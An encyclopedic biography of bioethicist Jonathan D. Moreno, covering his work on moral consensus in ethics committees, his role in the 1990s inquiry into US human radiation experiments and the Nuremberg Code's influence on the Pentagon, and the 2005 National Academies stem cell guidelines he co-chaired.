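# Jonathan D. Moreno: Career in Bioethics and National-Security Ethics

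## From philosophy to hospital ethics, 1973–1998

Jonathan D. Moreno (born 1952) is an American philosopher and historian of medicine, and David and Lyn Silfen University Professor Emeritus at the University of Pennsylvania. He wrote *Undue Risk* (1999), a history of secret state experiments on people, and *Mind Wars* (2006), on military uses of brain science. Readers turn to him on security and technology partly because he has advised the agencies he writes about. They include the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security and the FBI, according to *People*, a staff page of the science-policy center CSPO. The US Army's Training and Doctrine Command named him an official "Mad Scientist", according to the University of Pennsylvania's biography, *Jonathan D. Moreno*, and the Defense Department has funded some of his research. His next book, *Understanding Bioethics*, is due in 2027.

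Bioethics is the study of the moral questions that medicine, health policy and the life sciences raise. Moreno's encyclopedia entry *Consensus, Role and Authority of* dates the field's beginnings to the early 1960s, when dialysis could keep patients with kidney failure alive indefinitely but hospitals had too few machines and had to choose who would live. Disputes over organ transplants, genetic engineering, experiments on people and ending life-sustaining treatment soon followed. The philosopher Griffin Trotter, in *Moral Consensus in Bioethics* (2002), adds that the public no longer trusted the medical profession's values to settle such matters, and that the United States had no state religion to settle them instead. Bioethicists offered either moral expertise or a neutral place to debate them.

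Much of bioethics concerns informed consent, a person's voluntary agreement to treatment or research after learning what it involves and its risks. The *Belmont Report* (1979), a US statement of principles for research on people, divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. The doctor or researcher has to disclose the purpose, procedures, risks and alternatives, and the person has to understand them and choose without coercion or undue pressure. A signed form records consent but does not ensure that the person understood. Young children and some patients cannot consent, so someone else must decide for them, and many of the hardest hospital cases arise from these decisions.

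The *Belmont Report* came from a national commission, one of two kinds of advisory body that recur in Moreno's career. A president or Congress creates such a commission for a limited term to consider a given question, but it has no power to order anything. The philosopher Martin Benjamin, in *The Value of Consensus* (1995), quotes a passage by Morris Abram, who chaired a later presidential commission on medical ethics, and the lawyer Susan Wolf. They wrote that such a commission had "only the power of persuasion" and therefore needed near-unanimity. The second kind is the expert committee of the National Academies, private bodies that advise the government and the public. Usually a federal agency pays for a study and the Academies pick the committee members, who serve without pay. The National Research Council's *Committee Biographies* (2003), for instance, lists Moreno with seven specialists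 in radiation and statistics on the committee that reviewed the Pentagon's estimates of veterans' radiation doses.

Appointed members answer for a report's conclusions, while the staff do the research and much of the drafting. The two groups can disagree. Benjamin recounts that staff on Abram's commission wanted its volume on access to health care to speak of a right to care. Most commissioners and the staff's executive director did not, and the volume instead used the weaker phrase "societal obligation" to provide access. Ronald Bayer objected that this deprived badly served patients of the language they could use to press a claim. Moreno has worked in both roles. He was on the staff of the presidential radiation inquiry in 1994–95 and later sat on many Academies committees.

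### Training and first posts

Moreno earned his BA at Hofstra University in 1973, with highest honors in philosophy and psychology, and his PhD in philosophy at Washington University in St. Louis in 1977. His dissertation, *The Development of the Theory of Signs in the American Philosophical Tradition*, covered philosophers from Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), a founder of pragmatism, to Nelson Goodman in the twentieth century. A theory of signs explains how a word, a picture or a symptom comes to stand for something else. Peirce's theory has three parts: the sign, its object and the interpretation that connects them. The subject was far from medicine, but Moreno returned to Peirce in his later account of how a group can earn the right to be believed.

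Moreno then held a series of philosophy posts. His curriculum vitae (Moreno, 2021) lists a visiting assistant professorship at Swarthmore College in spring 1978, then assistant professorships at the University of Texas at Austin (1978–79) and George Washington University (1978–85), whose dates overlap. His work turned toward medicine in the mid-1980s. He spent the summer of 1983 as a visiting scholar at the Hastings Center, a bioethics research institute in New York State, and returned in 1984–85 as its associate for social and behavioral studies. That year he also held an Andrew W. Mellon postdoctoral fellowship with the Aspen Institute for Humanistic Studies. When George Washington promoted him in 1985, his new title covered health care sciences and child health as well as philosophy.

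He then became philosopher-in-residence at Children's National Medical Center in Washington. His own CV dates this post to 1987–88, but a reference-book entry, *Moreno, Jonathan D.*, gives 1985–89. In 1989 he moved to the State University of New York's Health Science Center at Brooklyn as professor of pediatrics and of medicine and director of its Division of Humanities in Medicine, and he stayed until 1998. While there, according to his CV, he ran a $25,000 foundation grant to organize a network of hospital ethics committees across metropolitan New York, served as executive secretary of a state AIDS council subcommittee on newborn screening, and sat on the state's organ transplant council from 1993 to 1997. He also co-wrote a textbook, *Ethics in Clinical Practice* (1994). He called himself a "hospital philosopher" in this period, and *Is there an ethicist in the house?* (Moreno, 2005),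 a collection of his essays, includes "Call me doctor? Confessions of a hospital philosopher".

Moreno has also described a family influence on this turn. His father, the psychiatrist J. L. Moreno (1889–1974), invented psychodrama, in which patients act out their conflicts with other people playing roles, and sociometry, a way of charting relationships in a group that anticipated social network analysis. Moreno told his father's story in the biography *Impromptu Man* (2014). In *Rediscovering the Impromptu Man*, an interview with Molly Petrilla about the book, he recalled that his father wanted him to go to medical school. That didn't interest him, but the relationship between doctor and patient did, and he thinks it helped bring him to bioethics. In the biography, he also writes that his father proposed a "group oath" in 1955 to supplement the Hippocratic Oath, because patients in group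 therapy hear one another's secrets.

In the essay *From bedlam to bioethics* (2015), Moreno acknowledged another debt, to his father's proposed discipline of "sociatry", which would treat people in their homes, workplaces and streets as well as in the clinic. Moreno had been a hospital ethicist for some time before he saw how much the idea had influenced him. He was judging his own father's influence in hindsight. His work on committees draws philosophically on Peirce and John Dewey, though it also shares his father's interest in how small groups behave.

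### *Deciding Together*

Moreno drew on his years around ethics committees in *Deciding Together: Bioethics and Moral Consensus* (1995). Trotter, who disagrees with much of it, called it "the first definitive treatise" on the subject. The book starts from what Moreno has since called the moral paradox of consensus. Western thought has long distrusted shared opinion. Plato responded to the jury's condemnation of Socrates by arguing that rulers should know the Good and leave opinion to the crowd. The tradition's admired figures, from Moses to Martin Luther King, Jr., stood against majorities. Yet a hospital has to decide what to do for a patient, and the committees that advise it look for agreement almost by instinct. Moreno (1995) asks why anyone should respect that agreement, and how small groups help to create or distort it.

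Moreno distinguishes consensus from compromise. In a compromise, the parties arrive with positions, defend the principles they care about most and give way on the rest. Benjamin describes a standard case, the British committee on embryo research chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. Some people thought an embryo had the moral standing of an adult, others thought the medical benefits plainly justified research, and the committee's majority recommended allowing research only in the first 14 days after fertilization. In a consensus, as Moreno uses the word, the members are puzzled by the problem and work out together the most defensible way to handle it. They arrive with views but do not insist that the solution include them.

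Consensus and compromise are hard to separate in practice, and most committees probably do some of each. *Deciding Together?*, an article on decisions in pediatric intensive care that borrows Moreno's title, finds that his attempts to distinguish them sometimes fail. It also notes that he admits some disputes are too entrenched for anything better than compromise. Benjamin expects complete consensus, on reasons as well as conclusions, to be infrequent because committees get questions on which people already differ and their members come from different backgrounds.

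Moreno advises groups whose members hold different moralities to keep the question narrow, because people who would never agree on a general theory can often agree on a case. In the encyclopedia entry he calls this "superficial" consensus, which he doesn't mean as a criticism. It does not depend on a "deep" consensus about moral foundations, and a failed attempt to reach the deep kind can break up the group. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin saw the same thing as a staff member of the commission behind the *Belmont Report*. Its eleven commissioners usually agreed, even on detailed recommendations, but gave different reasons depending on whether they were Catholics or humanists.

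The method has limits. Benjamin retells Ruth Macklin's account of a hospital committee that had to write a policy on blood transfusions for pregnant Jehovah's Witnesses, whose faith forbids transfusions. Some members held that a pregnant woman had the same right to refuse as any other adult Witness. Some physicians saw the fetus as a second patient and could not in good conscience accept a refusal that might kill it. After two years and several reversals, the committee gave up on a rule, described the competing principles and left the decision to patient and clinician. Narrowing the question could not help, because any rule had to settle the deep disagreement over the standing of the fetus.

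Philosophers have long objected that a committee's agreement does not make its conclusion right, since everyone on it can be wrong. A more technical version of the objection is that if bioethicists are experts in what people value, they can report those values as a survey would, but no "ought" follows from the report. Moreno accepts both points. Following his colleague Mark Kuczewski, he writes that agreement among bioethicists means nothing in itself. He judges it by the quality of the arguments and the conditions under which people made them: peaceful and reasoned exchange, a willingness to entertain unpopular views, mutual respect, and a hearing for everyone with a stake. In his view, a committee should ask whether its proceedings were fair and accurate, and stop worrying about whether its answer is objectively right.

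This modest answer explains why a good committee deserves a hearing, but it leaves open that a fair process may end in a bad recommendation. Benjamin goes somewhat further. He argues that when an institution or a country must have a single policy, informed and unforced agreement in a well-chosen committee is likely to respect all the reasonable positions, and that this gives the committee's conclusion some moral weight.

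The sharpest critics doubted that bioethicists could be fair. H. Tristram Engelhardt wrote in *Consensus Formation* (2002) that they sit on committees, testify in court and take payment as experts while acting as partisans of particular moral schools. Trotter charged that Moreno's account of a good process assumed the values under dispute without saying so, and preferred open bargaining between representatives of different communities.

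Moreno (2002) replied to both Engelhardt and Trotter in *Making Sense of Consensus*. He told Engelhardt that bioethicists had won credibility by keeping to cases, policies and middle-level principles, without any "single canonical" morality behind them. He also asked how Engelhardt had managed to see through ruling ideas if, as Engelhardt's closing argument had it, they merely express the interests of the powerful. He told Trotter that the values in question, among them respect, openness and candor, were plainly visible, and that bargaining cannot explain how each community acquired the values it brings to the negotiation. His example was American slavery, which political compromise contained for decades but could not resolve, and he wrote that moral consensus sometimes "arrives only in retrospect and following the fixing of bayonets."

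That last remark also counts against his own model, since a war did what deliberation had not. His reply answers the charge of concealment better than the charge of partiality, because values stated openly are still particular values. As Moreno acknowledges in his entry, many cultural groups do not accept the standard doctrines of truth-telling and informed consent, and a fair hearing gives them no reason to accept them. The critics may have overestimated the danger, however. Kuczewski pointed out that bioethicists helped shape public agreement on research and on ending life support, but that their widespread support for universal health insurance had no such success.

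### Bioethical naturalism

Moreno based his account of committees on a view of moral values he calls bioethical naturalism. Values arise in human life, out of "the rough-and-tumble of living conflict", and people test and revise them there. They do not need a source outside experience. Moreno took this from the American pragmatists. Peirce contributed fallibilism, the doctrine that any assertion must stay open to revision and that only a community can finally certify a belief as true. Dewey (1859–1952) applied the idea to ethics. He held that long-standing values have proved themselves through experience but need re-evaluation in new circumstances, much as scientists revise a hypothesis when new evidence comes in. On this view, an ethics committee is a small community of inquirers. In a 1988 article on such committees, Moreno had already concluded that consensus is less the goal of inquiry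 than a condition of it, because people need some common ground before they can investigate a problem together.

Lawrence Hultgren, reviewing Moreno's *Is There an Ethicist in the House?* in 2006, reports that Moreno traced the roots of bioethics to American naturalism, whose themes match the field's stress on autonomy and pluralism, rather than to analytic or Continental philosophy. Moreno concluded that bioethics is mainly American in origin. He also thought that academic philosophers had fallen into talking only to one another before bioethics, and that contact with cases had helped them break the habit.

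The obvious difficulty for naturalism is the gap between "is" and "ought." *Which naturalism for bioethics?* (2008) defends a moderate, pragmatic naturalism close to Moreno's, and argues that a strong version of the distinction helped to cut philosophical ethics off from major social problems. Even if so, the gap remains. A hypothesis in physics fails when a measurement contradicts it, but it is less clear what would show that a value had failed. Long survival cannot be the test, because slavery lasted for a very long time in many cultures. A naturalist can answer that slavery lasted only where the enslaved had no say in judging it. Moreno can give this answer because his rule is that everyone with a stake must get a hearing, but he must then treat that rule as more than just another hypothesis.

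## The radiation inquiry and the history of secret experiments, 1994–2003

Moreno was still a professor in Brooklyn when he joined the staff of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Clinton appointed in January 1994 to investigate US government radiation research on people. Two months earlier, the *Albuquerque Tribune* was about to publish Eileen Welsome's report on 18 hospital patients whom government-backed doctors had injected with plutonium in the 1940s. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary was already releasing files from the Cold War nuclear program, which her department had inherited. Press coverage of the experiments persuaded her that this history should be public too, according to the American Institute of Physics summary *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995).

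Moreno was senior policy and research analyst on the staff of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments in 1994–95, according to his National Research Council biography. Some accounts say that he served on the committee itself, which the bioethicist Ruth Faden chaired, but he was not one of the fourteen members listed in its *Committee Roster* (1994). In *Reassessing the Influence of the Nuremberg Code on American Medical Ethics* (1997), he described his job as helping the members understand the ethical standards of the period.

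Those standards affected how much blame the committee members could assign. They were judging people who had acted up to fifty years earlier, and the natural defense was that nobody then expected a doctor to ask for consent. The committee judged them by basic moral principles that hold at any time, the professional ethics that doctors widely accepted in those years, and the agencies' own policies. Historians knew least about the policies of the defense and nuclear agencies, and these became Moreno's subject.

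### What the committee found

Clinton asked for a history of government experiments from 1944, when researchers planned the first known one, to 1974, when the health department adopted regulations for research on people. He also ordered every agency involved to open its files, including secret ones. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* describes sixteen public meetings, more than 200 witnesses and hundreds of thousands of documents. The search turned up nearly 4,000 experiments, but the staff could not find the subjects' names or doses for most of them. The committee therefore chose eight kinds of case to study closely, including four that the press had made notorious.

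In the plutonium experiments, doctors injected patients with the metal to learn where it goes in the body, so that the bomb program could protect its workers. The patients stood to gain nothing. Officials kept the truth from them and their families, partly for fear of embarrassment and lawsuits.

The radioactive breakfast cereal was used in studies at the Fernald School, an institution whose residents included children with mental disabilities. The researchers used tracers, small amounts of a radioactive substance that show how the body handles a nutrient such as calcium. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *Areas of Inquiry*, part of an interim report of October 1994, groups this work with a Vanderbilt University study that gave radioactive iron to pregnant women. The committee members paid close attention to children because low doses of radiation are more dangerous to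 them than to adults. Children were also the only powerless group the members could readily identify, since research papers of the time rarely recorded a subject's class or ethnicity.

In research sponsored by the Defense Department, University of Cincinnati doctors exposed cancer patients' whole bodies to external radiation, a procedure called total-body irradiation. This was the last in a series of studies from which the government wanted data for nuclear weapons planning. Clifford Tidwell testified at a public meeting in May 1995 that his father had walked into Cincinnati General Hospital in October 1960 and died that November (Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, 1995). He said that no one in the family had signed for what the doctors did, and complained that the lead physician's lawyer had dismissed the accusations as nonsense. In other studies, researchers irradiated the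 testicles of healthy men in state penitentiaries to learn what radiation in space might do to astronauts.

The 925-page final report appeared in October 1995. It concluded that most of the experiments were tracer studies, most of which used adults and probably harmed nobody. Some children had received doses that raised their lifetime risk of thyroid cancer by more than would be acceptable today, and in several other studies patients died soon after doses linked to acute radiation effects. Much of the worst physical harm occurred outside the experiments. The government studied uranium miners but failed to require ventilation in the mines or to warn the miners adequately, and at least several hundred of them later died of lung cancer.

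The Advisory Committee found that doctors in the 1940s and 1950s commonly used patients as subjects without telling them. It blamed officials and researchers more for research that could not have benefited the subject than for research that might have. It also held officials morally responsible for failing to carry out their own agencies' rules, a judgment that depended on the archival work. In 1995 an agency could still do secret research on people and sometimes waive consent. The committee recommended ending all such waivers and requiring a panel of outside experts and citizens with security clearances to approve any secret study.

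### Apology, compensation and complaints

The committee recommended a personal apology to people whom researchers had used without adequate consent, or had chosen unjustly, in experiments that offered them no medical benefit. It recommended payment for two narrower groups. The first was people from whom officials had withheld information to avoid embarrassment or liability, and who had therefore lost the chance to seek redress. The committee counted 70 such people but knew the identities of only the 18 plutonium patients. The second was people physically injured by an experiment that could not have helped them, or by a controversial procedure that doctors had presented as standard.

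Clinton apologized on the government's behalf when Faden gave him the report. The administration's formal reply, the Department of Energy's *Building Public Trust*, accepted both tests for payment and reported settlements with the 16 plutonium families who had come forward. But it held that Clinton's general apology was enough for most subjects, though the committee had asked for more. Clinton also created a national bioethics commission. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Dilemmas of Experimenting on People* (1997), he later announced that informed consent rules would cover all secret research on people.

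Former subjects and their families objected to the committee's advice on notification. The committee had found nobody whom the government needed to trace for health reasons, and warned that a notice could bring anxiety, stigma and medical bills without benefit. Critics at a workshop in February 1996 said the government owed notice and medical follow-up to everyone it had wronged, whether or not they had been injured. Many did not trust the government to judge who needed help. In a partial concession, the administration promised to notify people who asked, people likely to qualify for compensation, and some whose risk was uncertain, but it added that most of the surviving records contained no names.

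The critics could have quoted the committee's own report, which said that people used without consent "were wronged even if they were not harmed." Yet the committee's main test for notification was medical. An offer to inform anyone who asks also does little for people who do not know there is anything to ask about.

### From Nuremberg to the Pentagon

The Nuremberg Code is a set of ten principles for experiments on people that American judges included in their August 1947 judgment against Nazi doctors. The first requires the subject's voluntary consent. Moreno's 1997 article says the judges found fifteen of the 23 defendants "guilty of atrocities." The usual count is sixteen convictions and seven acquittals, with seven death sentences and nine prison terms. The article's figure probably leaves out Helmut Poppendick, whom the court convicted only of belonging to the SS, not of atrocities.

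Much of the Code's wording came from Andrew Ivy, a physiologist whom the American Medical Association (AMA) sent to help the prosecution. The judges also repeated his claim that researchers already understood and followed such rules. *The American Expert, the American Medical Association, and the Nuremburg Medical Trial*, a chapter of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' final report, gives reasons to doubt this. The AMA approved a short version of Ivy's rules on December 11, 1946, two days after the trial opened, and printed it in small type among other business. Under cross-examination, Ivy admitted that no printed rules had existed in America before that month. Moreno asks why the judges needed to write the principles down if everyone already knew them.

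Moreno's account of what American officials did next begins with the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over much of the wartime bomb program. In March 1947, the AEC's medical and public relations staff recommended keeping a paper on the plutonium injections secret. Later that year, partly in response to the injections, the AEC's general manager sent two letters on experiments with patients to doctors at the University of California. The April letter required an expectation that the procedure might help the patient, and two physicians had to certify in writing that the patient had understood the treatment and its possible effects and had agreed to it. The November letter required "complete and informed consent in writing."

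By 1950 the AEC and the Pentagon were planning a nuclear-powered aircraft and wanted to know how much radiation its crew could safely absorb. Robert Stone, the doctor who had received the November letter, argued that only experiments on people could answer the question, and the planners considered using prisoner volunteers. Shields Warren, the AEC's head of biology and medicine, objected that it was "not very long since we got through trying Germans" for the same thing. The Navy favored the prisoner experiments, but the Army opposed them and wanted more animal studies. A Pentagon medical committee sent the proposal back for further consideration, though at least two of its doctors seemed willing to allow human studies that met the AMA's rules.

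The argument continued until October 1952, when Stephen Jackson, a Pentagon lawyer, told the Armed Forces Medical Policy Council that the department had to use the Nuremberg principles in their entirety because they "already had international juridical sanction." He added a ban on experiments on prisoners of war, and Anna Rosenberg, an assistant secretary of defense, added a requirement that consent be in writing. The council recommended the policy, but opposition inside the Pentagon was strong. Officials failed to win firm support from the three service secretaries before the Eisenhower administration took office, so they left the decision to the new defense secretary, Charles E. Wilson, a former head of General Motors.

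On February 26, 1953, Wilson signed the Department of Defense memorandum *Use of Human Volunteers in Experimental Research* (1953), which follows the Code almost word for word and is stricter in places. Volunteers had to sign a statement of the risks before a witness, and the secretary of the service concerned had to approve each experiment in writing. The memorandum also drops the Code's possible exception for deadly experiments in which the doctors themselves serve as subjects. But it applied only to research on atomic, biological and chemical warfare, and the only volunteers it named were service members and civilians on duty at the installations doing the research, not hospital patients.

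The Army later wrote the Code's language into its contracts with outside researchers. Administrators at Harvard Medical School became concerned about the clause in 1961. Joseph Gardella, an assistant dean, wrote that the Code was a response to Nazi atrocities and did not necessarily suit American research. He also doubted that sick people could follow complex information. Henry Beecher, an anesthesiologist on the school's administrative board, agreed to draft a statement of Harvard's own principles. He trusted the doctor-patient relationship more than consent to protect the sick. Harvard soon persuaded the Army to accept these principles in place of the Code.

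In 1966 Henry Beecher published an article on abuses in American research that did more than almost any other to change the field. He had also co-written papers on LSD in the 1950s. The US Army's chief surgeon in Europe had warned him that research for mind control violated the Nuremberg Code, according to Harvard Magazine's *Brief life of Henry Knowles Beecher, anesthetist and late-blooming ethicist* (2017). Beecher objected that the Code made consent look easy. In a 1965 talk that the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments cites, he called this a "naive assumption" and suggested that researchers ignored the requirement because real consent was difficult to obtain.

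### Why the rules changed so little

Many of the people who needed the rules probably never saw them. The Pentagon classified Wilson's memorandum Top Secret and did not declassify it until August 1975. The committee found little evidence that it reached those who ran human experiments at atomic bomb tests. A few of those experiments met some of its requirements, apparently by coincidence. The AEC's letters were also poorly distributed. In 1951 an information officer at its Los Alamos laboratory had to ask headquarters what the policy on human experiments was.

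Enforcement was weak too. The Army issued its own instructions in June 1953 but did not specify which experiments needed its secretary's approval. The National Academies' *Veterans at Risk* (1993), a study of mustard gas testing, cites a later criticism that this "loophole" permitted "selective compliance." In *The Only Feasible Means* (1996), whose title comes from the opening of Wilson's memorandum, Moreno had already pointed to a deeper fault. The policymakers argued about whether to allow experiments on people, although such experiments were already under way, and left open the ethical questions of how to conduct them.

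In the 1997 article, Moreno emphasizes the culture of medicine most. Lawyers and administrators wrote the rules, which researchers found irrelevant or unrealistic. Consent seemed reasonable for healthy volunteers, who by the early 1950s were most of the subjects in radiation experiments. Doctors resisted it for sick patients, whom they thought they were already protecting. The Code also had no provision for children, so following it literally would have stopped vaccine research. In 1959 a committee of the National Society for Medical Research proposed that consent could be "reasonably presumed." The World Medical Association's 1964 Declaration of Helsinki let doctors forgo consent in research that might help a patient, if asking was not "consistent with patient psychology."

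These explanations fit the evidence, though the Pentagon was to blame for the secrecy and doctors for the medical culture. Doctors could hardly follow a memorandum that the Pentagon hid from them. But doctors at Harvard read the Code's terms in a contract and got them removed, so circulating the memorandum more widely would probably not have been enough on its own.

### How far the documents support Moreno

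Most scholars had held that the Nuremberg Code had almost no effect in the United States. The historian David Rothman wrote that Americans saw the defendants as "Nazis first and last," and so thought a code written in response to them was irrelevant at home. Jay Katz, a Yale psychiatrist and law professor who sat on the radiation committee and added his own statement to its report, said the profession considered the Code good for barbarians but unnecessary for ordinary physicians. Leonard Glantz found that it had little influence on federal regulations. George Annas found that no American court cited it until 1973, and that national security generally prevailed over it in cases about Cold War experiments. When the Supreme Court refused in 1987 to let an Army sergeant sue over secret drug experiments, only dissenting justices invoked the Code.

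Moreno agreed that the Nuremberg Code had not reached the medical profession, but argued that it "did flourish in the councils of the national security establishment," where few had looked. The documents support this claim for the Pentagon after 1950. The Pentagon's lawyer treated the Code as valid law, and the secretary of defense adopted nearly all of it twenty years before a court first cited it.

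His case for the AEC is weaker. The April 1947 letter predates the Code by four months. The committee found no mention of the trial in the agency's papers from that year, and was certain only that officials feared lawsuits and bad publicity. Moreno thought it "reasonable to assume" that they knew of the trial. Warren's remark makes this likely, but he made it three years later. The Los Alamos officer compared the AEC's policy to the AMA's rules, which also came from Ivy, but he could have known those rules without knowing the Code.

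The Wilson memorandum had been public since 1975, and *Military Personnel as Research Subjects*, an encyclopedia entry, bases its account of the 1953 rules on earlier work by Annas, Glantz and a co-author. The newly declassified papers revealed the three-year argument behind the memorandum. They also show that the Code's influence in the Pentagon was mixed, since Wilson's text authorized experiments as well as restricting them.

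The revision therefore leaves much of the standard view intact. Rothman and Katz were writing about doctors, and Glantz's survey, as Moreno notes, did not cover the defense establishment. The encyclopedia entry also says that Cold War researchers paid little attention to the 1953 rules. Moreno's evidence matters more for assigning blame, because senior officials knew the standard and put it in writing, so they could not claim that it came later.

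Moreno also explained how consent eventually prevailed, in terms close to his bioethical naturalism. People first applied the Code to prisoners and the oppressed, then to all healthy subjects, then to sick people who could not benefit from an experiment, and finally to those who might. He credited "a growth in moral perception" rather than logic, and thought scandals had pushed it forward. The best known scandal was the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

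### *Undue Risk* and the atomic veterans

Moreno, by then at the University of Virginia, wrote about a wider range of experiments in *Undue Risk: Secret State Experiments on Humans* (1999). The book runs from Walter Reed's yellow fever research around 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991, when American troops had to take a botulism vaccine that the Food and Drug Administration had not approved. It also covers LSD studies, the recruitment of Nazi scientists, and more than 200 Army field tests between 1949 and 1969 that released bacteria in American cities without residents' knowledge.

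In *Undue Risk*, Moreno concluded that military experiments on people will continue and that they "can be done ethically." His model was the Army's infectious disease research program at Fort Detrick, Maryland. The Center for American Progress, a think tank where he later worked, reprints two reviews on its page about the book. *Publishers Weekly* called the book "chilling" and "meticulously documented," but also "coolly detached," and found Welsome's *The Plutonium Files*, which covers some of the same events, "far more powerful." *Scientific American* ended its review with Moreno's claim about ethical experiments.

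One good program is enough to show that ethical military research is possible, but making such research standard practice is harder. Wilson's memorandum required consent free of any constraint, but soldiers must follow orders, and the Gulf War vaccine was compulsory. The legal doctrine behind the 1987 Supreme Court case also bars service members from suing the government for injuries "incident to service," so they have less protection than civilians if the safeguards fail.

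Moreno's next official work on radiation concerned the atomic veterans, the more than 200,000 service members who took part in nuclear tests. The radiation committee had found that the tests were not themselves experiments on people, though researchers used a small number of the troops as subjects. Veterans with certain listed diseases could receive compensation automatically. Many others depended on dose reconstruction, an estimate of past exposure that specialists make from surviving records. The committee noted complaints that the government had spent more on these estimates than on paying veterans. According to the Department of Energy report, however, most of the estimated doses were too low to raise the risk of disease significantly.

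Moreno was an appointed member of the National Academies committee that reviewed the Pentagon's dose reconstruction program in 2003. Fellow member William Brady had spent decades monitoring radiation at the Nevada Test Site and had advised the National Association of Atomic Veterans, according to the National Research Council. The committee found that the program's average estimates were generally sound but that it often set the upper limits too low, so veterans did not always get the benefit of the doubt that the rules promised them.

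## Stem cell guidelines, the Penn chair and the politics of science, 1998–2024

Moreno moved from Brooklyn to the University of Virginia in 1998 to take an endowed chair in biomedical ethics and run the university's bioethics center. He held both posts until 2006, according to his CV on the University of Pennsylvania's website. While at Virginia, he co-led a $180,000 foundation project to recommend a national policy on new operations, which surgeons can try without the outside review that new drugs must pass. In 2003–04 he was president of the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities, the field's main professional society in the United States.

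He also kept working for the government, serving from 1998 to 2000 as senior consultant to the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which Clinton had created after the radiation scandal. *Moreno, Jonathan D*, a list of his papers at Penn, includes a commission staff working paper on research with people with impaired decision-making ability. Such people may be unable to consent, but researchers often need to study their illness. He sat on a health department advisory committee on research subjects in 2001–02 and declined a seat on its successor in 2003.

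### The 2005 stem cell guidelines

Embryonic stem cells can multiply for a long time in the laboratory and turn into almost any kind of cell in the body. In 1998 James Thomson's team at the University of Wisconsin became the first to grow human embryonic stem cells. The cells came from a blastocyst, an embryo a few days old with about 200 cells, which a couple had donated after infertility treatment. Researchers hoped to replace the cells that patients lose to Parkinson's disease, diabetes or spinal injury. But taking the cells destroys the embryo, which many opponents consider the killing of a human being.

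The federal government paid for very little of this work. Since the mid-1990s Congress has barred federal money for research that destroys embryos. In 2001 President George W. Bush allowed funding for research on stem cell lines (self-renewing cultures that each descend from a single embryo), but only those that existed before August 9 of that year. Officials first expected about 60 lines, but by 2005 the number was about 22, all grown on mouse cells that might carry animal viruses, as the introduction to the National Academies' *Guidelines for Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (2005) recounts.

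Private companies, universities and some states continued to fund embryonic stem cell research with their own money. Much of the oversight of research in the United States is a condition of federal grants, so the laboratories they funded worked under a mix of state laws, patent licenses and their own rules. No regulation dealt specifically with embryonic stem cells.

The National Academies appointed a committee of ten to write voluntary rules, with Moreno and Richard Hynes, a cancer biologist at MIT, as co-chairs. A federal agency usually pays for such studies, but only the Academies and two foundations paid for this one. The committee held a two-day public workshop in October 2004 and published its guidelines on April 26, 2005.

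The National Academies committee sorted research into three classes. Laboratory work on existing cell lines, without animals or patients, could go ahead after the reviews that institutions already required, provided the researcher documented where the lines came from and that the donors had consented. More sensitive work also needed approval from an embryonic stem cell research oversight (ESCRO) committee, which each institution was to set up. This class covered the creation of any new line, the transfer of human embryonic stem cells into animals, and research in which the scientists might learn who the donors were. An ESCRO committee would include scientists, experts in law and ethics, and members of the public. It would judge scientific merit as well as ethics, because no federal funding agency would do so.

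The last class was research that nobody should do "at this time." The committee ruled out growing a human embryo in the laboratory beyond 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, the first sign of the body's axis, whichever came first. It also ruled out putting human embryonic stem cells into the blastocysts of other primates, or any embryonic stem cells into human blastocysts. The primate rule covers only blastocysts, although newspapers and Moreno (2005), in *Final Word*, described it as a ban on putting human embryonic stem cells into monkeys of any age. The committee also barred breeding animals that had received human cells, since some of those cells might have become eggs or sperm. For other mammals, it asked for strong scientific justification where human cells might contribute to the brain in a "major organized way."

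The rules on donors were the most detailed. Couples had to consent when they donated an embryo, even if they had agreed years earlier, and could withdraw until researchers used it. Anyone whose egg or sperm was used to make the embryo also had to consent. The consent form had to state that the embryo would be destroyed, that the cells might live for many years and end up in animals, and that the donors would get no share of any profits. Nobody could pay for embryos, eggs or sperm, though women who provided eggs for research could recover their direct expenses. Researchers could not ask a fertility clinic to produce more eggs than the patient's treatment needed.

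The guidelines had no legal force. In the National Academies' *Guidelines Released for Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (2005), Moreno admitted that the committee was "hesitant to recommend another bureaucratic oversight entity" but said the burden was justified because the research was so new and controversial. The committee hoped that funders, journals and universities would make compliance a condition of their support.

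### Whose consensus?

Opponents of the research replied that the guidelines created only an illusion of consensus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stem Cell Research Standards Offered*. Douglas Johnson of the National Right to Life Committee said their authors "obviously don't share the ethical perspective of most Americans." Senator Sam Brownback of Kansas called them an attempt to "put a good face on an unethical line of research." But the leaders of California's new stem cell agency, who were about to distribute $3 billion in grants, thought the guidelines laid the groundwork for a national consensus.

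The committee presumed that the research was important and would continue, and asked how to do it responsibly. It did not try to settle whether the research was right. Its model was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists reassured Congress and the public by agreeing on safeguards for experiments that combined DNA from different species. In their preface for the National Academies, Hynes and Moreno acknowledged that some people "deeply and sincerely" believed the research would undermine the dignity of human life. The co-chairs thought ethical doubts called for careful oversight but not necessarily prohibition.

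Moreno had recommended such narrow questions in *Deciding Together*, and the method failed here for the same reason as in the hospital dispute over blood transfusions. People who think an embryo is a person do not want better rules for destroying it. They could speak at the workshop, but the committee had closed their main question before the workshop began. The guidelines therefore recorded an agreement among people who already accepted the research, and the critics were right that this was not a national consensus. Johnson's claim about most Americans was weaker, since even Wesley J. Smith, a conservative critic at the Discovery Institute, conceded that most polls by then showed support for the research.

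Smith made more specific complaints in *Misguidelines*, in the Washington Examiner. He wrote that supporters of the research had earlier assured the public that they wanted only embryos left over from fertility treatment, and that the Academies now accepted embryos made for research, including by cloning. The guidelines do allow this after ESCRO review. He added that the 14-day limit prohibited nothing, because no laboratory could then keep an embryo alive for more than about ten days, and that the phrase "at this time" left room to loosen the limits later.

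Later events supported part of this last complaint. In 2016 two teams grew human embryos for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the 14-day rule. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its flat ban on growing embryos past 14 days, as Smith might have predicted.

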